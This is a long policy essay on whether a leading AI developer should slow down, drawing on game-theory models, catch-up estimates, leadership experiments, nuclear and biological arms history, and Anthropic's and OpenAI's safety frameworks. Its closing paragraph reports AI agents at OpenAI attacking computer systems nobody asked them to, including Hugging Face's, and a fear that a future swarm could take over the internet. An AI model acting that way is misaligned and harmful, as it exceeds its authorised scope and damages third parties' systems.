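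The rules also gave leaders their own reason to be careful. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so an Unsafe move added to a leader's danger but did not hurt a follower who went on to lose. Because only Unsafe moves gained ground, a leader who was a full step ahead had moved Unsafe two more times than the rival and so had built up more risk. Fear of falling behind might explain why followers took more chances after mutual Safe play, but so might a calculation of what each player had to lose.

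To explain the copying, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Some players always made the same move, while others chose an opening move and then copied their rival's previous move. In the reference case, the simulation favoured copiers who opened Safe when the maximum risk was 90%, and copiers who opened Unsafe when it was 60%. Two copiers who open with the same move keep repeating it, so the first Unsafe move can do much more damage than its immediate effect suggests. This supports treating an initiator differently from a rival that copies it.

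Setbacks in this experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results cannot show whether a leading company would use its lead to protect other people, or whether a follower would hold back for their sake.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer considering a pause needs to know its lead in months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes two ways to measure it. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

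Estimates for the United States and China show that the size of a lead can differ from the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, put the American lead at about four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. That one-year estimate is a judgment about a situation that has never occurred, whereas Epoch AI measured the gap between past models.

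Catch-up can take longer than the calendar lag because followers copy. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. As they approach a leader that has stopped, they have less left to copy and depend more on their own research. In Gan's simplest version, the follower moves at speed *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

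A calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months fit this formula if copying initially provides about 80% of the follower's progress. The table uses these figures to show the follower's speed after the leader stops, as a share of the leader's old speed, and the remaining gap, in months of the leader's old progress.

| Months since the leader stopped | Follower's speed | Capability gap | Catch-up time left |
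|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 4 | 59% | 2.9 | 8 months |
| 8 | 35% | 1.1 | 4 months |
| 12 | 20% | 0 | 0 months |

Suppose the follower has a calendar lag of six months and the leader stops for four months to do safety work. In that time the follower closes about half the gap, because the first half is easier to copy. The leader could still stop for another eight months before losing first place, rather than the two months you get by subtracting four from six.

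If the leader then returned to its old speed, its lead would grow again, since the follower would have less to copy than before the halt. A year after the restart, the gap would be about 5.4 months of progress, close to the original six. If the leader slowed to a fifth of its old speed instead of stopping, it would advance about as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, so its lead would keep shrinking but the follower would never pass it.

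The halt also slows the follower, whether or not it wants to slow down, to 59% of its earlier speed after four months. Lawfare describes the reverse case, in which a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up because knowledge leaks. This is a reason to doubt the premise that a unilateral slowdown would not make the world safer, at least when the follower relies heavily on the leader's work.

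Leading companies usually have much less time than leading countries before a follower catches up. In a fuller version of Gan's model, where computing power keeps growing, a follower that is six months behind and has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. It takes less than six months because the follower has more computing power than the leader had when it made the same progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closer to this case than China is, and their models have recently replaced each other at the top of the rankings within weeks. If one of them stopped for four months, it would probably lose the lead.

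Growing computing power also shortens the time a country needs to catch up, even if the capability gap stays the same. In Gan's example, if the leader and the follower both paused, a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after a year, and 5.7 if it restarted after two. The leader would seem as far ahead as before, but would have less time to respond.

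### What the leader can do with the time

A lead weakens the excuse of competitive pressure only if the leader could use the extra time to make people safer. Nobody knows how productive safety research would be during a pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a scenario in which the final model, without any safety research, would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit allows. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months and reach the limit in about 17 months.

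Developing that model at full speed would take 18 months, and a year of catch-up time would extend the deadline to 30 months. The developer might therefore meet the limit without losing its lead, although it would also need computing power to develop the model. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough.

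The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%. But a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk raises the chance to 97%, because the leader slows down mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and a less careful follower could catch up.

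These percentages come from assumptions about the future and depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the opposite weakness, because its follower creates no danger of its own until it catches up. A leader considering a slowdown should count the risk from its followers' systems as well as from its own.

### From a weaker excuse to a duty

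A leader can lose its excuse for racing without acquiring a duty, because it would need no excuse if racing did no harm. A race that benefits both firms, as in Fudenberg and Koh's lowest range, could still be wrong if it put many other people in danger. The leader's weaker excuse also does not give its followers permission to be careless, since their systems endanger outsiders too.

A leader could object that it should save its lead for later. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is most valuable when AI is doing much of the research, because the danger is greater then and AI systems can also help with safety work. A leader that uses up its lead now may have nothing left by then. But the project also warns that a leader that waits may never slow down, because a government might change its mind or a dangerous system might arrive before anyone agrees that it is time. So even a leader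 that saves its lead should decide now, and carefully, when to use it.

A leader's responsibility also depends on what it knows about its lead. If it cites competitive pressure as an excuse, it should have tried to estimate its catch-up time and not just its calendar lag, since confusing the two could make it think it has half as much time as it really does. If it has no good estimate, a small slowdown is easier to justify than a long halt, because it can watch how quickly its rivals approach and speed up again if necessary.

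The excuse of competitive pressure is weakest when the delay is short compared with the time rivals need to catch up. If the forecasters are right about China, the United States could halt for four months and still be ahead, so it could not refuse by saying it would lose the race. It could still object to a two-year halt that China did not join. A company only a few weeks ahead can cite competitive pressure to refuse either halt, but not to refuse a three-day safety test.

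## Whether others slow down when the leader does

A leader that slows down can make the world somewhat safer even if nobody follows, because its own most powerful system arrives later and its rivals have less to copy. The case that the leader has a duty to slow down first is much stronger if its rivals then slow down too. Even a leader that cares only about profit may gain by slowing down if it expects its rivals to do the same, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It therefore needs some idea of how they will react.

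When the leader slows down, followers might too, because they are less afraid of losing. A company that cut its safety tests from twelve weeks to four because the leader was about to release a model could restore some of those weeks if the leader postponed the release. But it might also see the delay as a chance to overtake the leader.

Followers might also copy the leader's visible example. A leader that delays a model for extra tests shows that a company can survive the delay, and its rivals then have to explain to employees and journalists why they are doing less. Finally, the leader's restraint can make it easier for governments to pass rules, because legislators who worry that a rule would hold back their country's best company have less to fear if that company already follows it.

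### One lab's restraint in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another paper by Gan (2026), considers how rivals would react if they cared only about their own payoffs. It models three identical labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three.

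With Gan's numbers, finishing a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because the profits come earlier, and by another 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win a commercial prize. One lab's delay reduces the total danger by only a third as much as a delay by all three, so labs that decide separately accept another month only if a month's delay by all three would cut the sum of the monthly risks by at least about 8.3 percentage points (3 × 2.75). A common rule that delays all three leaves their chances of the prize unchanged, so the labs would jointly gain from another month if it cut the same sum by 0.25 points.

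Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximized their joint profits, they would devote 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% risk. They could still finish because their computing power doubles every six months, so even 0.06% eventually amounts to a lot. A more moderate cut, from 50% to 25%, would delay the finish by only about four months.

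If only one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only part of the way:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's gain that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals' response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points by which the risk falls. If they had gone on spending 50%, Gan's formulas imply that one lab's near-total halt would still have cut the risk from 75% to about 61%. A common rule that delayed all three labs by at most a year would reduce the risk more, to 47%.

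The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one lab out of contention, each of the other two expects to win the prize half the time instead of a third of the time, so it would lose more in a catastrophe. But a head start over the remaining rival also becomes slightly more valuable, which gives each lab a reason to speed up. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is worth less than three times what each lab would keep without it, a small act of restraint by one lab makes the others speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others.

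The 75% risk is a judgment that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and the labs' racing speed is also an assumption. If the risk were 25%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%, but the reduction would be much smaller. The three labs also start level, so none of them is a leader. A real leader's halt might achieve more than the table suggests, because its rivals would have less to copy, but it might achieve less if a more reckless company took its place. The labs in the model set their research shares only once, and they cannot imitate the restrained lab or ask a government for a common rule, so Gan's figures cover only the effect of having less to fear from a rival.

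### Leading by example in the laboratory

Economists have studied whether people follow a leader's example, using games in which each player gains by doing something that harms the group. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) wanted to know whether a country that cuts its pollution alone inspires others to do the same. Twelve groups of five people played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. In each round, the players decided how much to invest in a "public bad", which paid the investor but harmed everyone. The leader, when there was one, invested first, and the other four saw the amount before choosing their own.

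In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, followers invested an average of 13% less in the public bad when a leader set a good example. Leaders benefited from this too, but by less than they lost through their own restraint. The working-paper version also reports that total payoffs were significantly higher with a leader.

A companion study, *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000), sets out the payoffs of such a game. Each player has 20 tokens. Moving one from a harmless project to the harmful one raises that player's earnings by 0.2 but lowers each of the other four players' earnings by 0.1. If everyone puts all their tokens in the harmful project, each earns 4, and if nobody puts any in, each earns 8. A selfish player will still put in all 20 tokens, whatever the leader does.

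Suppose the leader invests nothing in the harmful project and each follower responds by cutting back from 20 tokens to 15. The leader's earnings fall from 4 to 2, while each follower's rise from 4 to 6.5, and the group's total rises from 20 to 28. To break even, the leader would need each follower to cut its investment by half a token for every token the leader cut. A leader that considers only its own earnings will often decline to go first, even when the others would gain much more than it lost.

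Later experiments have mostly used public goods games, in which players contribute money that benefits the whole group. In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) pooled data from 14 of them. Players gave 38% of their money on average when everyone decided at once, and 51% when a leader went first. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than their followers. The improvement lasted through the repeated rounds. The experimenters chose leaders at random, so the improvement did not depend on finding unusually generous ones.

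Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, similarly found that followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave. Leaders therefore tended to end up with less than their followers, but they were usually no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader.

Some findings are less encouraging for AI. Eichenseer found that leadership worked less well when the role changed hands frequently, as the lead in AI does. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, found that leaders influenced what followers contributed at first, but followers later responded more to one another. A second company slowing down might therefore influence the others more than further restraint by the leader, and a company that openly refused to slow down could undo much of the leader's effect.

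Followers also seem to care whether the leader loses something by showing restraint. Van der Heijden and Moxnes had groups play some rounds with a leader who lost nothing directly by showing restraint, and concluded that the leader's incentives probably mattered to followers. Similarly, an AI company that delayed a model it could not have sold anyway would probably not lead many others to slow down.

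Unlike followers in these games, AI developers can overtake the leader or win a prize by ignoring its example, so they may imitate it less than the players did. But companies also have reputations and employees to think about, while the players were anonymous, and this may make companies imitate the leader more. The experiments make it plausible that some rivals would follow a leader part of the way, but they cannot show how many AI companies would.

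### The hydrogen bomb

A few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for their view. All eight at the meeting opposed an all-out effort. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them recommended an unconditional refusal, which they saw as an opportunity of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the bomb. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

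None of them relied on the Soviet Union to show the same restraint. If it built the hydrogen bomb anyway, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They recommended holding back on one especially destructive weapon while producing more atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield.

President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of 10 megatons, about a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

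Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later concluded that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov's inside knowledge of the Soviet programme gives his opinion weight, but he was a young physicist at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions. Stalin also died in 1953, before either country had a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could easily carry.

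The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, defended the committee even assuming that the Soviet Union would have ignored its example. York thought the American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that its fallout might have given them clues. He judged that without that test, their own bomb would probably have come in 1957 or 1958. The United States would have started a crash programme after a smaller Soviet test in 1953 and had a hydrogen bomb by early 1956. In the worst case he thought plausible, the two countries would have finished at about the same time, which would not have upset the balance because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years and the United States could produce weapons faster.

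Soviet designers later denied learning anything useful from the fallout, which weakens York's case for such a long delay. But he and Sakharov disagree less than they seem to, because Sakharov argues that Stalin would not have chosen to slow down, while York argues that the Soviet programme would have gone more slowly whatever Stalin chose. York thought American restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, but was still worth trying because the benefit would have been enormous and the risk small.

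The Soviet Union had also responded to American work before Truman's decision. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort and added a second team of theorists, including Sakharov. Fuchs had passed on the information in 1948, though, when the American work had a low priority. American restraint could hardly have influenced Soviet leaders unless they knew about it and believed it was real.

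### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People who want a leader to restrain itself first hope for this outcome, but Kennedy's announcement was only one of its causes. The three governments had been negotiating on and off since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened all of them. In the same speech Kennedy announced that the three governments had already agreed to new talks in Moscow.

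His gesture also gave up fairly little. Both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, and the treaty let them continue testing underground, which they did for more than 25 years. France and China did not sign, and both later tested in the atmosphere. Still, the agreement ended most of the fallout, and each side could check on the other from a distance, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is very hard to hide.

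The same three countries had less success with an earlier halt. They stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. A rival may therefore actually stop and later resume. Kennedy's condition protected the United States against this by leaving it free to resume as soon as anyone else did.

President Nixon went further in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons regardless of what other countries did and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. Britain had proposed a treaty banning them that summer. The Soviet Union at first insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, but in 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk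 and killed more than 60 people. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but continued its weapons programme. The treaty provided for no inspections, and a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Nixon may still have been right to give up American biological weapons first. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it gave up little, and most other countries eventually joined the treaty. If the United States had kept its biological weapons, the Soviet programme would probably have continued anyway.

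AI development is partly visible to outsiders, like nuclear testing, and partly hidden, like work on biological weapons. Outsiders can see a large data centre in satellite images, but not what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Followers could therefore pretend to match a leader's slowdown, as the Soviet Union pretended to match Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They may also suspect the leader of pretending. A leader that wants others to follow has to let them check that it has slowed down.

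### From one company's policy to twelve

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the best-known test of whether AI companies copy one another's precautions. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before it trained or released a model with those capabilities. In a review of the policy's effects, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had frameworks of this kind by March 2026.

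The order of events is consistent with rivals following a good example, but governments were also pressing companies to act. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the international AI summit it hosted in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Some of the 11 might have written their frameworks without Anthropic's example. But Anthropic's policy had given them and the governments a model, and Williams and Freund note that many companies based their frameworks on it.

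The frameworks also helped make regulation easier to introduce. Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, now require the largest developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A company that already had such a plan could not credibly argue that writing one was impossible. Once a law applies to everyone, complying with it puts a company at little disadvantage to its rivals. But these laws do not impose the limits on the speed of AI development that company leaders sought when they called for pacing in 2026.

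Copying a framework amounts to copying restraint only if the framework makes companies do something they would rather avoid, and there is some evidence that it has. Anthropic's framework required it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced similar filters for biological weapons. These filters take work to build and can annoy legitimate users, but they do not slow down development of the next model.

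A leader can reduce the danger even if its rivals copy only its safeguards and don't slow down, but Gan's model suggests that the reduction is much smaller than it would be with a common limit on speed. If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. The labs also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, because hurrying has become less dangerous, and they leave nothing for customers. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan applies this to an accord that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

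Anthropic had also hoped its policy would help persuade other companies and governments to act. If a model crossed one of the danger thresholds, the company planned to show them the evidence. But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to prove that it was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic took the precautions anyway, but the uncertain evidence gave its rivals little reason to do the same.

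### When the leader retreats

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The new version of the policy also turned some of the most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it could not achieve some of these alone, and that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers might take the lead. It kept the safeguards it already had.

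Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The experiments suggest this worry is reasonable. Eisenkopf and Kölpin point out that a leader who contributes little can lower what followers give. If followers take the leader's conduct as a guide to what is reasonable, they will copy a leader who does less as well as one who does more.

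An earlier sign of this appears in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but the two companies faced the same competition and could have reached the idea separately.

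The same uncertainty will affect any attempt to blame Anthropic for what other companies do after February 2026. The evidence of imitation would be stronger if a company that had shown no sign of changing its policy dropped a promise to pause and cited Anthropic's reasons. It would also matter whether the company copied the other half of Anthropic's change, a promise to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it has not released. A rival that copied the weaker promise on pausing but not the reports would be using Anthropic as an excuse.

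Keeping the old promise might not have set a better example, because a promise that everyone expects a company to break gives rivals little reason to slow down. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't honour. But they also say that Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals.

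The new policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can introduce them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will make the same commitment. If they all did, the first company to introduce a better safeguard would have good reason to expect the others to follow, which would make going first more worthwhile. The commitments would change nothing if no company improved on the existing safeguards.

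## What leading companies have promised to do with a lead

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities fell well short of a danger threshold or stronger safeguards were working. These requirements applied regardless of Anthropic's position in the race. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a narrower promise to delay, which depends on what its competitors have and do.

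Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change with something close to the third premise of the symmetry claim, that a company slowing down alone would not make the world safer. But the policy, which took effect in July and was still current in mid-November, makes an exception for a company that is clearly ahead. Anthropic has therefore accepted that a leader can have obligations that a follower does not.

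### Three promises and a gap

An appendix to the policy contains three promises about competitors.

| Promise | When it applies | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead clause | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
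| Matching clause | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good overall |
| Improvement clause | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

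If Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival is careless or secretive, the policy does not require Anthropic to delay. The lead clause does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the matching clause does not apply because Anthropic lacks strong evidence that every rival is careful. Yet a close race with a careless participant is about the most dangerous situation the policy could cover.

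Anthropic would still have to maintain its existing safeguards and publish its risk reports. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix leaves out, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But it has not promised to pause in those cases, so its rivals can't rely on it to do so.

The clauses resemble the pacing pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader waits for the follower and the two then advance together no faster than safety allows. The lead clause covers the waiting and the matching clause covers the joint advance, but the matching clause stops applying if even one competitor is careless. A follower that wants to be careful therefore cannot count on Anthropic to do the same after the follower catches up, unless it also trusts every other competitor to be careful.

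### Whether the lead clause already applies

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if capabilities, measured in effective computing power, used to grow ninefold in a year, they would now have to grow 81-fold.

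On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended its prospectus to state that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements can both be true, since the filing relied on expectations of future models. For the lead clause, however, it is enough that Anthropic will "imminently" develop such a model, and the filing does not give a date.

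In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner reports that the private version of Anthropic's figures implied a speedup of 1.97, just under the required 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by that date.

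The condition about competitors is harder to meet. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, was starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. So the clause probably did not require a delay in November, even though Anthropic had just regained first place in the rankings.

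### A two-month lead and a twelve-month lead

Let *L* be the leader's catch-up time in months, *W* the months of safety work needed to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and *m* the shortest lead, in months, that the leader considers significant. The policy doesn't specify any of these values. If the clause applies, the leader stops for *W* months or *L* − *m* months, whichever is shorter. If *L* is below *m*, the leader doesn't stop.

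Suppose that *m* is three months and that the leader does all of this safety work during the delay.

| Lead (*L*) | Safety work needed (*W*) | Delay | Work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 12 months | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |

With a two-month lead, the clause would probably never apply, because a rival two months behind will "soon" have the model on almost any reading. If Anthropic did treat one month as a significant lead, it would stop for a month and complete a quarter of the work.

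The clause guarantees time for safety work, but not necessarily enough. With a 12-month lead, Anthropic could finish four months of work and still be eight months ahead, which is presumably the result it had in mind. But if the work took 15 months, Anthropic would resume development after nine, with the most capable models in the world and no strong argument that they are safe.

The duty therefore ends when rivals catch up. This is reasonable in that a company that is no longer ahead cannot delay the most capable system by stopping. But a company level with its rivals can still reduce the danger. Anthropic's clause would place no duty on any of the three equal labs in Gan's model, yet a near-total halt by one of them cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, even though that lab was no more reckless than the others.

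Leads among American companies have lately lasted weeks, so the clause would seldom apply to any one of them. It fits the United States as a whole better, since the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay together, their main competitors would mostly be Chinese, and the three companies would have roughly the twelve-month lead in the table. This is a strong argument for a common rule among American labs, and a reason not to expect much from a single lab's promise.

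### Who decides that there is a lead

Anthropic interprets its own policy through its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of it. The officer and the chief executive approve the risk reports and the resulting plans, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those its rivals create anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

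So the people who would lose most from a delay decide whether one is due. Outsiders have some influence. When a risk report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one independent reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. METR's review of the July models shows that a reviewer can disagree in public. But METR also reported that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing forecasts about future models, and a decision about a lead depends on such forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers.

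In July 2026 Anthropic also revised the threshold so that a company would not meet it if AI were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant. The change is defensible, because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway improvement. But it made the threshold harder to reach, and it came a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic might have reached it. On the other hand, Anthropic declared in November that it had met the revised threshold, when it could have waited for firmer evidence.

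The demand for "clear evidence" makes the clause weaker still. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that no rival will build a highly capable model within a year, it is probably far ahead, but few people would call that clear evidence, so the clause would not require a delay. Anthropic could make the mistake of stopping when a rival is close, which may lose its lead to a less careful company, or of continuing when no rival is close, which endangers people without protecting them. The wording guards only against the first mistake, which is usually easier to correct because Anthropic could restart as soon as it learned of a close rival. It would be better to require a delay whenever Anthropic thinks it more likely than not that no rival is close.

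As written, the clause gives a company a reason not to investigate its rivals. Labs keep some of their best systems secret, and a leader that makes little effort to find out about them will never have clear evidence that it leads. Anthropic can also avoid the duty by taking a competitor's boasts at face value, such as an announcement that it will automate its research by spring. The policy requires Anthropic to publish what it knows about competitors when it uses their risks to justify its own, but not when it only doubts that it is ahead.

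One remedy is to hold a company to the same estimate of its lead everywhere. A company about to sell shares wants investors to think it is well ahead, but under the lead clause it is better off believing the race is close. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the day before the shares began trading. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about uncontrollable systems in public while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. Tegmark is a committed opponent, but Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, also took self-improvement to be the core of the business plan, noting Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals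 without self-improvement.

The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest are another possible remedy. If the same group worked inside several leading companies, it could tell each company whether it was clearly ahead, so companies could no longer use not knowing as an excuse.

### OpenAI's promises as a follower and as a competitor

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, covered the case in which another project has the lead. OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it if it was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter left the details to later agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

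This is a duty for a follower. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises would work well together if both companies kept them. Suppose Anthropic were 12 months ahead and needed 15 months of safety work. Under its clause, it would restart development early for fear of its rivals. But if OpenAI had stopped competing and lent its researchers, and no other company was close, Anthropic could take the full 15 months, or finish sooner with the extra help.

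OpenAI has continued to compete, and it could easily justify this by denying that Anthropic is close to AGI, that Anthropic will get there first, or that Anthropic is careful enough to deserve help. As in Anthropic's policy, the company that made the promise judges whether the conditions hold. Anthropic's promise lapses if it believes it has no significant lead, and OpenAI's lapses if it believes nobody is ahead of it. When both companies think the race is level, neither promise applies, so both benefit from describing the race as the symmetry claim does.

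By contrast, a clause that OpenAI added in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

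A competitor's carelessness can thus lower OpenAI's standards, which is worrying in a race. Still, OpenAI's clause is better drafted than Anthropic's in two respects. It applies only after a rival has released a system, not when OpenAI merely expects a release. OpenAI must also announce that it is using the clause, whereas Anthropic can decide that it lacks a significant lead without telling anyone.

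### From the September essay to the November delay

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

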